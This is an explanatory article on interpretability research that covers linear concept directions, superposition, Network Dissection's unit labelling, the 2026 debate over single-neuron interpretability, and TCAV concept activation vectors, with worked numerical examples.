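# Mapping human concepts onto the internal activations of neural networks

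## What a concept is and where a network could hold it

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a chess position, into an output, such as the label "zebra" or a move. Programmers write a training procedure that adjusts the numbers inside the network until its outputs are good, rather than writing the rules that connect input to output. Nobody can tell how the finished network works just by reading those numbers. Along the way from input to output, the network computes long lists of intermediate values. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks work, search these lists for concepts people already have, such as stripes in a photograph or king safety in chess.

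A doctor who uses a network to grade eye scans has a practical reason to ask whether it relies on the same signs that doctors do. More generally, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) point out in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* that if a network's internal values bear no resemblance to human concepts, people will have trouble understanding any faithful explanation of its decisions.

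### A layer with three units

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the total. One common function, the ReLU, replaces negative totals with zero and leaves other totals unchanged. Suppose a unit has the weights 1 and −2. If it receives 4 and 1, the total is 2 and it outputs 2. If it receives 1 and 4, the total is −7 and it outputs 0.

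A unit's activation is its output for a given input. A layer's activations, written in a fixed order, form a vector, and the space of all such vectors is the layer's activation space, with one dimension for each unit. In image networks, "unit" can also mean a channel, a pattern detector that the network applies at every position in the picture. A layer of channels produces a stack of grids, one per channel. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) flatten this stack into a vector whose length is width times height times number of channels.

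Here is an invented layer with three units and its activations for four photographs.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Dot product with (0.6, 0.8, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra | 7 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Horse | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Striped shirt | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| Plain shirt | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Unit 3 alone holds the concept "animal", outputting 2 for the animals and 0 for the shirts. The network has no single unit for "striped". Sorting the photographs by unit 1's activation gives the order plain, striped, plain, striped, and sorting them by unit 2's gives the same pattern, so no cut-off on either unit separates the striped photographs from the plain ones.

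A weighted combination of the two units does separate them. A direction in activation space is a list of weights, one for each unit. The dot product of an activation vector with a direction is the sum of each activation times its weight. For the zebra and the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0), this is 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 5. The striped shirt also comes out at 5, while the horse and the plain shirt come out at 3, so a cut-off at 4 separates the striped examples from the others. Because this direction has length 1, the dot product measures how far the activation vector extends along it. Reading a single unit is a special case, since the activation of unit 3 is the dot product with (0, 0, 1).

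Some concepts fit neither description. An artificial example is "a striped animal or a plain garment", which applies to the zebra and the plain shirt but not to the horse or the striped shirt. The activations of the zebra and the plain shirt, added unit by unit, come to (8, 4, 2), and so do those of the horse and the striped shirt. For any weights, the dot products of the two pairs therefore have the same total, so no cut-off can have both members of one pair above it and both members of the other below. The layer still contains the information, and a researcher could recover it by measuring "striped" and "animal" separately and comparing the answers, but that comparison is an extra, non-linear step.

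A layer may also lack a concept. If a colour photograph and its black-and-white copy produce the same three numbers there, no later calculation on those numbers can recover the colour.

### Why researchers look for directions

Most methods for finding concepts assume that a concept corresponds to one direction in the network's activation space. This assumption is usually called the linear representation hypothesis. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gave it the form that later work adopted. The paper defines "features" as properties of the input that a network represents, whether or not people have names for them. In this version of the hypothesis, each feature has a direction, and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature in the input.

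They expect this because of how networks calculate. A layer mostly computes weighted sums, so a unit in the next layer can pick up a feature in one step if its weights match the feature's direction. A feature stored in a non-linear way would take several layers to retrieve. This makes directions a convenient format for a network, but it doesn't show that networks use no other.

Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which every feature has a direction, from a weak one, in which some do. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. Some language models, for example, arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version can't be refuted, because a defender can call any failure an exception. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, calls the hypothesis a useful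 approximation that holds in some settings, which seems the right way to treat it.

If a network represents concepts as directions, in some layers there is no reason to expect a concept to line up with a single unit. Elhage and colleagues give the example of word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words inside a language model. An engineer could mix all the coordinates of these vectors and undo the mixing in the next set of weights, and the model would behave exactly as before, so nothing makes the individual coordinates special. A function such as the ReLU breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. That makes features more likely to align with units but doesn't guarantee it.

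### More concepts than units

A layer with *n* units has at most *n* directions at right angles to one another. It can store more than *n* features if their directions overlap, an arrangement Elhage and colleagues call superposition. The overlap causes interference, meaning that a reading along one feature's direction also picks up part of every other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of when a network can hold more features than it has dimensions. Three features share two dimensions, with directions of length 1 at 120 degrees to one another. If the first feature is present with strength 2 and the others are absent, the readings along the three directions are 2, −1 and −1. A ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, leaving the correct strengths of 2, 0 and 0. But if all three features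 are present with equal strength, their directions cancel, and the activation vector is the same as if none were present. The scheme therefore works for features that rarely occur together.

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. Larger layers have far more room than these examples suggest, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

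Superposition also affects what a search can find. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features share a single dimension, one raising the activation by 1 and the other lowering it by 1. If each occurs independently in 1% of inputs, a decoder with a ReLU fails only when both occur at once, which happens in one input out of 10,000. The best linear decoder recovers only half of the variation in each feature, however rare the features are. Researchers usually search with a linear probe, a small model trained to predict a concept from activations, so a low score does not show that the layer lacks the concept.

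Units that respond to unrelated things account for much of the appeal of superposition, but they do not prove it. The standard example, which Anthropic (2023) repeats, is a unit in the image network Inception v1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Two features can have directions at right angles to each other and at 45 degrees to two units. Both units then respond to both features, even though the feature directions do not overlap and a simple rotation would separate them.

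The example has been in dispute since October 2026. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for Inception v1, and blames faults in the network's architecture and weak tools for studying it. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the unit responds to a V shape that cats and cars share, and Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

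Evidence from language models suggests that part of the disagreement is over what to measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each unit adds to the output instead of only at what makes it respond. They found that units added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. A unit that never does this could still respond to cats on one occasion and cars on another. The finding bears on how much of the mixing in real networks superposition explains, but not on the arithmetic of superposition, which holds for toy networks in any case.

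### Three working definitions of a concept

Before searching for a concept, researchers have to specify it in a form they can compare with activations. Kim and colleagues specify it with a set of examples. For "curly", a user collects pictures of curly hair and curly textures, and the concept is whatever the collection illustrates. The network's training data need not contain the label, and in some experiments 30 pictures from a search engine were enough. This method suits concepts that people recognise easily but cannot put into a formula.

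In their work on chess, McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that assigns a number to every input. Their simplest example returns 1 if the side to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other functions return a count, such as the difference in pawns, or a graded score, such as how freely one side's pieces can move compared with the other's. A function can label a hundred thousand positions without human help, but someone must be able to write it first, and a programmer's score for king safety only approximates what a grandmaster means by the phrase.

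Both approaches start from something people already know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, wanted a definition that would also cover ideas found only in the machine, because they think human and machine knowledge only partly overlap. They define a concept as a unit of knowledge. "Knowledge" means that it helps with a task, as knowing what a beak is helps someone identify birds, and "unit" means that it contains nothing irrelevant. They test whether a concept transfers by teaching it to another agent and checking whether that agent gets better at the task. They assume that concepts lie along directions, and accept that they may miss some as a result.

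Whether a researcher finds a concept in a network can depend on how they define it. Lee and colleagues recount a study of OthelloGPT, a network trained on move records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to tell black discs from white were right only 62–75% of the time. When the researchers relabeled the discs "mine" and "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. A researcher who tried only the first labels could have concluded that the network has no linear representation of the board. Lee and colleagues therefore want any claim about a linear representation to name the model, layer, concept and data.

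Kim and colleagues also describe the goal of all such searches, an interpretation, as a map from one vector space to another. The first space, *E*<sub>m</sub>, represents the state of a network and has axes such as activations. The second, *E*<sub>h</sub>, represents human thinking and has concepts as its axes. If the map uses only weighted sums, they call this linear interpretability.

For the invented layer above, such a map could turn the three activations into two numbers: the dot product with (0.6, 0.8, 0) for "striped" and the activation of unit 3 for "animal". The zebra's (7, 1, 2) becomes (5, 2). The map loses some information, because activation vectors that differ only along the direction (0.8, −0.6, 0) end up at the same point. Kim and colleagues expect maps to be incomplete, since a map may fail to explain parts of the network's state and will never cover every human concept.

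The map also doesn't show whether the network uses the information the map reads off. A dot product that tracks a concept well meets only the first of two conditions for saying that part of a network represents the concept, as set out in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023). The first is that the part becomes active when the concept is present. The second is that removing or altering the part changes the network's predictions as losing the concept would.

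### Why chess is a harder test than photographs

An image classifier may contain a concept such as "striped" only because people supplied the photographs and chose the categories it had to learn. McGrath and colleagues raise this possibility for networks trained on human data and labels. They also point out that the networks in early successes did not exceed human performance, and may have been easy to interpret because they were relatively simple. A fair test needs a system that learned without human examples and performs its task better than people do.

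DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero meets both conditions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how it combines a neural network with a search procedure. For any position, the network gives a policy, which is a probability for each possible next move, and a value, which is the expected result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. The search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, explores continuations from the current position, favouring moves that it has rarely tried, that the policy rates as likely and that lead to high-value positions. When choosing a move to play, it prefers those it has explored most. AlphaZero starts training with random settings and the rules of the game, then plays against itself, with the search choosing moves for both sides. Each training step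 shifts the policy towards the search's choices and the value towards the actual results, and the improved network is used in the next games. After 700,000 steps, AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, the 2016 computer chess champion, winning 28 and drawing 72.

The version of Stockfish in that match scored a position with a weighted sum of features that human experts had designed, including king safety and piece mobility, so finding king safety inside it would not be a discovery. Nobody put king safety into AlphaZero. Its chess network passes each position through twenty blocks of layers, and each block outputs 256 numbers for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 activations.

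AlphaZero is an imperfect test. Its input already distinguishes kings from pawns and records castling rights, so the most elementary chess concepts come with the rules. Its superhuman play also depends on search, whereas McGrath and colleagues examined only the network. They argue that if human concepts appear in this network, they will probably appear in other strong networks. That may generalize too far, because the fixed rules and clear result of chess could push any good player, human or machine, towards the same ideas. But finding human concepts in AlphaZero would still show that a network can arrive at them without copying them from human games.

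## Matching single units to labelled concepts in image networks

The simplest place to look for a concept is a single unit. Researchers used to do this by eye, collecting the pictures that activate a unit most strongly and describing what they have in common. That takes too long for large networks, and two people may describe the same unit differently. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) instead scores each unit by comparing the parts of a picture where it responds with the parts where people have marked a concept.

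### From activations to a score

The concepts come from Broden, a set of images merged from five existing datasets. It covers 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects, their parts and whole scenes. Most labels mark which pixels show the concept, though texture and scene labels apply to a whole image. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

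The method then scores every unit against every concept, without any further training:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation at each position in its grid.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5% of these activations exceed. Each unit has its own threshold.
3. Enlarge each grid to the size of the labelled image, estimating the values between grid points, and keep the pixels that reach the threshold. These pixels are the unit's mask.
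4. Divide the number of pixels that lie in both the unit's mask and the concept's mask by the number that lie in at least one of them. This is the intersection over union, or IoU.

For unit *k* and concept *c*, with *M* as the unit's mask and *L* as the concept's, the formula is:

IoU<sub>k,c</sub> = Σ |M<sub>k</sub>(x) ∩ L<sub>c</sub>(x)| / Σ |M<sub>k</sub>(x) ∪ L<sub>c</sub>(x)|

The sums run over all images *x* that have labels of the same type as the concept, so responding in images where the concept is absent lowers a unit's IoU. If the IoU is above 0.04, the unit counts as a detector for the concept. If a unit is above the threshold for several concepts, it gets the label with the highest IoU.

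Suppose a unit's mask covers 1,000 pixels, the mask for "lamp" covers 4,000, and they share 400. Together they cover 1,000 + 4,000 − 400 = 4,600 pixels, so the IoU is 400/4,600, or about 0.087. The unit easily passes the threshold, even though 60% of its mask shows something other than a lamp and it misses 90% of the lamp pixels. With masks of this size, an overlap of 193 pixels would have been enough.

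The cut-off is stricter than it looks, however, because the unit's mask is so small. In the lamp example, even a mask entirely on lamps would score only 0.25. If a concept fills more than an eighth of the pixels, a mask covering 0.5% of them can't reach 0.04. A mask of that size placed at random would score about 0.005 at most. A unit that passes therefore has its strongest activations on the concept far more often than chance would predict, though it may also respond to other things and miss some instances of the concept.

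The label also describes only those strongest activations. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) tried other thresholds in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, a longer account of the method. With looser thresholds, more units matched general concepts such as colours. For example, a unit that had matched paintings and another that had matched horses both matched brown instead.

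### Checking the labels against people

The researchers tested the labels on a version of AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, trained to recognise scenes such as kitchens and coasts. People had already written short descriptions of each unit, and other raters had decided which were valid. New raters then saw a phrase and fifteen images, with the regions that most activated the unit highlighted, and voted on whether the phrase described most of those regions. They didn't know whether a person or the method had supplied the phrase.

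| AlexNet layer | Units with a valid human description | Approval of human descriptions | Approval of automatic labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The percentages leave out units that people could not describe. In the fifth layer, 71% of the 194 units they could describe is about 138 units, a little over half of the layer. Raters approved 75% of the automatic labels for object units in that layer but only 39% for texture units, although they approved 96% of the human descriptions of texture units.

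Some of the disagreements show that a high overlap score cannot be used to tell apart two concepts that usually occur together. The method labelled one unit "chequered" where people saw windows, and another "crosswalk" where people saw horizontal lines. Many windows have a chequered pattern and a crosswalk is a set of parallel lines, so in each case both labels fit many of the same pixels.

### Units compared with random directions

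With 1,197 concepts to choose from and a cut-off of 0.04, almost any direction in a layer might match a concept. Earlier research had suggested this by finding no difference in interpretability between single units and random combinations of units. Bau and colleagues tested the possibility by rotating the activation space of AlexNet's fifth layer, replacing its 256 units with 256 random directions at right angles to one another.

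Suppose a layer has two units, one measuring "striped" and the other "animal". After a rotation of 45 degrees, the first new unit gives their sum and the second their difference, each divided by √2. A plain horse and a striped shirt can now produce the same reading on the first unit, and neither unit tracks either concept by itself. The rotation loses no information, since adding and subtracting the new readings and dividing by √2 recovers the old ones.

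In AlexNet, the rotation reduced the number of distinct concepts with a matching unit by 80%. Smaller rotations reduced it less. The rotated layer was as useful for classification as before, since the next layer can undo the rotation. Zhou and colleagues confirmed this by retraining the upper layers of an AlexNet that started with an accuracy of 50.3%. It reached 51.9% with the original activations and 51.7% with rotated ones.

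This is the best evidence in the study that the matches are real. The study tested the random directions with the same vocabulary and cut-off, and far fewer concepts matched any of them. Training had aligned AlexNet's units with human concepts more closely than expected by chance, which fits the earlier point that functions such as the ReLU give individual units a special status. The experiment also shows that a network can lose most of its matches and still classify just as well, so a network with few matching units may still represent the concepts in another form.

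Random directions are a weak baseline, though. The experiment does not compare units with directions fitted to a particular concept, which might match that concept better than either units or random directions do. It does give a reason to distrust inspection by eye. The images that most strongly activated one random direction looked like a consistent set of heads, but over the whole dataset that direction matched heads less well than the best single unit did.

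### Missing concepts, weak matches and unused units

The method can undercount the concepts in a network. A unit can match only concepts labelled in Broden, and Zhou and colleagues mention the corner of a room as one that the dataset lacks. A unit that responded only to the legs of wooden stools would also score poorly, because it would cover so little of the area labelled "chair". The method also misses concepts that several units represent jointly, such as "striped" in the invented layer of the previous section.

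Freiesleben thinks it also overstates the matches it finds. The best examples in the original paper reach an IoU of only about 0.3, and the paper doesn't justify its cut-off of 0.04. Even in ResNet, the architecture with the most matches, only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off, and only about a quarter of Broden's concepts have a matching unit. Some concepts have too many matching units, up to 37 for "airplane".

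The scores are low partly because the masks are small. The 37 airplane units might also respond to different kinds or views of airplanes, which a single label cannot distinguish. But the complaint about the cut-off is fair. Bau and colleagues point out that changing the cut-off leaves the ranking of networks the same, which supports comparisons between networks but doesn't justify calling a unit with a score of 0.05 an airplane detector.

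A match also doesn't show that the network uses the unit. The most direct test is to remove units and see what the network can no longer do. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) responded to evidence that units which respond selectively to one class contribute little to a network's overall accuracy. It found that such units do matter for particular classes, and that averaging over all classes hides this. Freiesleben considered the effect small, putting the typical loss at about 8% of a class's accuracy, with 50% in one extreme case, and concluded that removing all 37 airplane units would probably do little harm.

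A test in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) casts doubt on that prediction, because it shows that a small group of units can be essential to one class and nearly irrelevant to the rest. When the researchers removed four of the 512 units in one layer of a scene classifier, its accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%. Removing the 20 units most important for ski resorts lowered it to 53.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Accuracy over all scene classes barely changed, from 53.3% to 52.6%.

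This counters the claim that selective units do nothing, but it only partly meets Freiesleben's condition that removing a unit should have the same effect as losing its concept. A unit may matter for recognising ski resorts because of something its label describes badly.

### The 2026 dispute over single units

Because Network Dissection gives each unit only its best label, its totals don't show which units respond to several things. Zhou and colleagues noticed some of these units in GoogLeNet (also known as Inception v1), where one responded to horses and dogs and another to white ellipsoids and jets. They described both as generalisations, meaning that each unit had learned something broader than any one label. Other researchers saw such units as polysemantic, or responding to unrelated concepts.

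By 2023 the second reading had become common, and Anthropic wrote that the neuron was not a natural unit for human understanding. Cammarata recalls two results from that year that seemed to confirm this reading for language models. When Anthropic graded the units of a small model on a 14-point scale, the median unit scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found about 1.7% of units interpretable by its most generous measure.

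Cammarata now argues that most units have a coherent function. The last layer of Inception v1 once seemed to have almost no interpretable units. Cammarata retrained the network with a different architecture but the same size and training data, and 99–100% of the units in that layer were then easy to interpret. In smaller versions, units covered broader concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car, but did not combine unrelated ones. Cammarata thinks that many apparent mixtures arise because a unit's function spreads to neighbouring concepts during training. One unit first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain the string "iy".

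Cammarata estimates that about 90% of units in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately, while another 7% have two related jobs and 2–4% remain unexplained. The 90% cannot be compared directly with the 1.7%, because the models, the tools and the idea of a single job all differ. Cammarata says the 90% figure depends on how many weak activations one includes and how broadly one defines "one thing". A unit for the Titanic, for example, responds weakly to stories of other voyages and to steam engines. Broden's concepts were fixed before anyone looked at the units, whereas someone who describes a unit after seeing its activations can widen the description until it covers all of them.

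A description of a unit is more credible if it makes correct predictions. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper co-authored by Cammarata, had AI agents describe units in another Qwen model. Using only a description, a second model could distinguish passages that activate the unit from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text makes this an easy test, but models could also use the descriptions to write passages that activated the units more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Most units had a single or dominant role, although some responded to several unrelated things. Units had most of their influence when their activations were extreme, which somewhat supports Network Dissection's focus on the strongest responses, at least in language models.

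Shone and Dunlap judge units by what they add to the output, which can lead to a different interpretation of a unit than judging it by its inputs. In their example, one unit in a Llama model promotes the word "John" both in text about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in text about the author of the fourth Gospel, although these inputs have little in common. A method that uses only inputs, such as Network Dissection, would treat such a unit as a mixture or label it with whichever input matched best.

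Another argument for studying units in language models is that a model needs few of them at any moment. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model needs as few units as directions from sparse autoencoders, which are separate models trained to find more interpretable directions. Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied for each input, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%.

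inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, applied the same limit on added error to 23 open models. As the Gemma 3 models grew from the smallest to the largest, the share of units they needed fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if every one of those units had a clear meaning, nobody could read an explanation of that length. Nor does a small share show that each unit has one job, and inneratom-ai has yet to test the 90% estimate.

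Other critics doubt how far the findings extend. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, expects at least some of the work to transfer to other models but notes that nobody outside the leading laboratories knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of a top model's inner workings.

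Both sides may be right about different parts of a language model. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects superposition in the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer adds its results, but not in the units that compute those results. Linsefors argues that compression is more necessary in the residual stream and that superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. If this is correct, researchers could read many concepts from these units individually but would need directions to read concepts in the residual stream.

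The new evidence is strong enough to reject the view that units in general are impossible to interpret, though the 90% figure is a preliminary estimate. A unit with a clear meaning may still be a poor detector of the concept someone cares about. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), Shone and Dunlap used single units to detect harmful text. The units generally did better than keyword or similarity searches, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

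## Learning a concept's direction from examples

A classifier trained on labelled examples can use every unit in a layer at once. If the classifier is linear, its weights form a direction in the layer's activation space. Kim and colleagues use this direction to represent the concept and call it a concept activation vector, or CAV. Their method, Testing with CAVs (TCAV), measures how often moving the activations slightly along the CAV would raise the network's score for a class such as "zebra". It works on an already trained network without retraining it.

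### The algorithm

1. Choose a concept, a class and a layer. Collect pictures that show the concept, sometimes as few as 30, and random pictures as counterexamples.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the layer's activations.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activation vectors apart.
4. Take the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept examples, and scale it to length 1. This is the CAV.
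5. For each picture of the class, calculate how fast the class score changes as the activations move along the CAV.
6. Count the share of pictures for which the score rises.

The first two units of the invented layer from the start illustrate steps 3 and 4. The striped examples have the activations (7, 1) and (3, 4), and the plain ones have (5, 0) and (1, 3). A linear support vector machine, a common choice of classifier, finds the boundary with the widest gap on either side. Here that boundary is the line 0.6*a* + 0.8*b* = 4, where *a* and *b* are the activations of the two units. All four points lie at a distance of 1 from it. The CAV for "striped" is therefore the direction from the earlier example, (0.6, 0.8).

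Step 5 needs some notation. Let *f*<sub>l</sub>(*x*) be the activations of layer *l* for the picture *x*, and let *h*<sub>l,k</sub> be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for class *k*. The sensitivity of the score to concept *C*, with CAV *v*, is a directional derivative:

S<sub>C,k,l</sub>(x) = lim<sub>ε→0</sub> [h<sub>l,k</sub>(f<sub>l</sub>(x) + εv) − h<sub>l,k</sub>(f<sub>l</sub>(x))] / ε = ∇h<sub>l,k</sub>(f<sub>l</sub>(x)) · v

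The symbol ∇ stands for the gradient, a list of the rates at which the score changes as each unit's activation increases. Suppose the gradient for one zebra photograph is (0.8, −0.3), so the zebra score rises with unit 1 and falls with unit 2. The sensitivity is 0.8 × 0.6 + (−0.3) × 0.8 = 0.48 − 0.24 = 0.24. Moving the activations by 0.1 along the CAV would therefore raise the zebra score by about 0.024. The photograph counts as positive because its sensitivity is greater than zero.

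The TCAV score is the share of positive results among all the pictures *X*<sub>k</sub> of the class:

TCAV<sub>C,k,l</sub> = |{x ∈ X<sub>k</sub> : S<sub>C,k,l</sub>(x) > 0}| / |X<sub>k</sub>|

If 83 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive sensitivity, the score is 0.83. This means that a small push towards "striped" would raise the zebra score for those 83 photographs. It doesn't mean that 83% of the photographs show stripes, or that stripes supply 83% of the evidence for "zebra". A score near 0 means that the push usually lowers the class score, and a score near 0.5 means that it has no consistent effect.

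The count does not depend on the size of the effect. A photograph with the gradient (0.8, −0.59) has a sensitivity of only 0.008, yet it counts as much as the one with 0.24. Kim and colleagues mention that one could use the magnitudes instead. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) does so by replacing the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve, so that a sensitivity close to zero counts as roughly one half rather than zero or one.

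### Testing a score against chance

A layer often has many thousands of units, while the two sets of pictures contain only dozens of examples. A linear classifier can nearly always separate so few points in so many dimensions, even if the pictures in both sets were chosen at random. Even a collection of pictures with nothing in common therefore produces a concept activation vector (CAV).

A meaningless CAV can also get an impressive score. If the gradients for different zebra photographs are similar, a direction that happens to raise the class score for one will raise it for most. In the extreme case, the layer feeds into the class score through a single weighted sum. The gradient is then the same for every photograph, so any CAV scores exactly 0 or 1 unless its sensitivity is zero.

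To guard against this, Kim and colleagues refit the CAV many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random pictures each time. They use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, halving the usual significance threshold to allow for multiple tests, and discard concepts that fail. In one middle layer of GoogLeNet, for example, some CAVs for "dotted" gave a high score for zebras. The test removed them, and the remaining CAVs consistently ranked "striped" as the most important concept.

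A concept can pass this test and still matter little. If 500 refits give an average score of 0.53 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the standard error is 0.2/√500, or about 0.009. The average is then more than three standard errors above 0.5, so the concept passes, although it raises the class score barely more often than it lowers it. The refits also share the same concept pictures, so the test accounts for chance in the random draw but not for a poor choice of concept pictures. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) found that a larger random draw often makes the CAV more stable without making the score more stable.

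### Relative CAVs

Separately fitted CAVs for related concepts tend to point in similar directions. For example, pictures of brown hair and pictures of black hair both differ from random pictures mainly by showing hair. For a finer comparison, Kim and colleagues train the classifier to separate the two concepts from each other. The resulting relative CAV points from black hair towards brown hair, and features that the two sets share have little influence on it.

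The same approach works for more than two concepts. A researcher can fit a relative CAV for "striped" by using striped textures as the positive examples and a mixture of dotted and meshed textures as the negative ones. A high TCAV score means that moving the activations towards stripes and away from dots and meshes raises the class score. It doesn't show that stripes matter more than concepts outside the comparison, such as the shape of a horse.

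### Findings in two image classifiers

Kim and colleagues first checked whether CAVs captured the intended concepts by using them to sort other pictures. Among pictures of stripes, the three most similar to a CAV for "CEO" showed pinstripes, and among pictures of neckties, the three most similar to a CAV for "model women" showed women wearing neckties. The CEO result supports the method but is also a reason for caution, because a CAV represents whatever distinguishes its example pictures, which for chief executives apparently includes their suits.

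On pictures held out from training, the classifiers behind the CAVs for colours did well in every layer. Those for people and objects did better in later layers, which fits earlier evidence that networks build complex patterns out of simple ones.

The main experiments applied TCAV to every layer of GoogLeNet and the last three layers of a later classifier, Inception V3, often with relative CAVs. Some results were as expected, with "red" important for fire engines, "striped" for zebras and "Siberian husky" for dogsleds. For dumbbells, "arms" was the most important concept. An earlier visualisation had suggested this link by showing an arm holding a dumbbell, and TCAV quantified it.

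Other results pointed to biases. "Female" was highly relevant to the class "apron", and the score for ping-pong balls depended on race, as an earlier study had suggested. Nobody had trained the networks to recognise gender or race. The influence of race grew towards the final layers, whereas textures such as stripes had their influence in earlier layers. These findings are good reason to inspect the training photographs, though the score alone can't show whether a network reacts to women or to something else the example pictures of women share.

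The researchers also tested the method on images made to fool the network. They got the network to classify random noise as a zebra with 100% confidence, and an imperceptibly altered ordinary photograph as a zebra with 99% confidence. In both cases, the distribution of TCAV scores differed from the usual one for zebras. The researchers suggest that such differences could help detect these images, but they did not build or test a detector.

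### Captioned pictures and saliency maps

These results are hard to check because nobody knows independently what GoogLeNet relies on, so Kim and colleagues built a test case in which they could find out what a network relies on. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption in each. In one version of the data, the caption always named the object. In others, a random word such as "rabbit" replaced the correct caption with a set probability. They trained four networks, each on data with a different amount of caption noise.

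Each network could learn to use the picture, the caption or both. The researchers tested each network on pictures without captions to find out which it used. If accuracy stayed high, the network must have been using the picture. This test gives only an approximate ground truth, because it measures what the network can do without a caption, not how it weighs the two when both are present.

They then fitted one CAV for the pictures of each class and another for its captions. To isolate the caption, they randomly shuffled all the other pixels. For cabs, all four networks relied mainly on the picture and had high TCAV scores for it. For cucumbers, the networks trained with noisier captions were more accurate on pictures without captions, and their TCAV scores for the picture were also higher. The scores therefore matched the networks' behaviour for both classes, although two classes are a small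 sample.

Kim and colleagues used the same networks to evaluate saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. Fifty people recruited online looked at maps for networks trained with no caption noise or with 100% noise. In each of six tasks, they saw four pictures with their maps, rated how important the picture and the caption were on a 10-point scale, and said how confident they were.

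People using the maps identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. In more than half of the conditions, they either saw no significant difference between the two concepts or chose the wrong one.

This is strong evidence against judging a concept's importance by looking at these saliency maps. It is weaker evidence that TCAV is better for people, because the participants never had to interpret TCAV scores. The comparison also favored TCAV because the researchers had already chosen the two concepts to test, whereas a saliency map can draw attention to something nobody thought of testing.

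### Grading eye scans

The medical test used a network that grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable disease that threatens eyesight. Grades run from 0 for no disease to 4 for the most severe. Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as microaneurysms (tiny bulges in the blood vessels) and scars from laser treatment. Kim and colleagues fitted CAVs for these signs and discussed the results with a medical expert.

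At level 4, the TCAV scores were high for the signs that doctors use and low for one that they don't. At level 1, however, the score was fairly high for a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with level 2. This matched the network's known error of often grading level 1 cases as level 2. The expert said she would like to tell the network to give this type of aneurysm less weight at level 1.

The result shows how TCAV could help to diagnose an error by identifying a specific medical sign as a possible cause. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by reducing the network's sensitivity to that sign and checking whether its grades improved.

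### A difference of means

Later researchers kept the idea of a concept direction but found the direction in other ways. The simplest is to average the activation vectors of the concept examples and subtract the average for the counterexamples.

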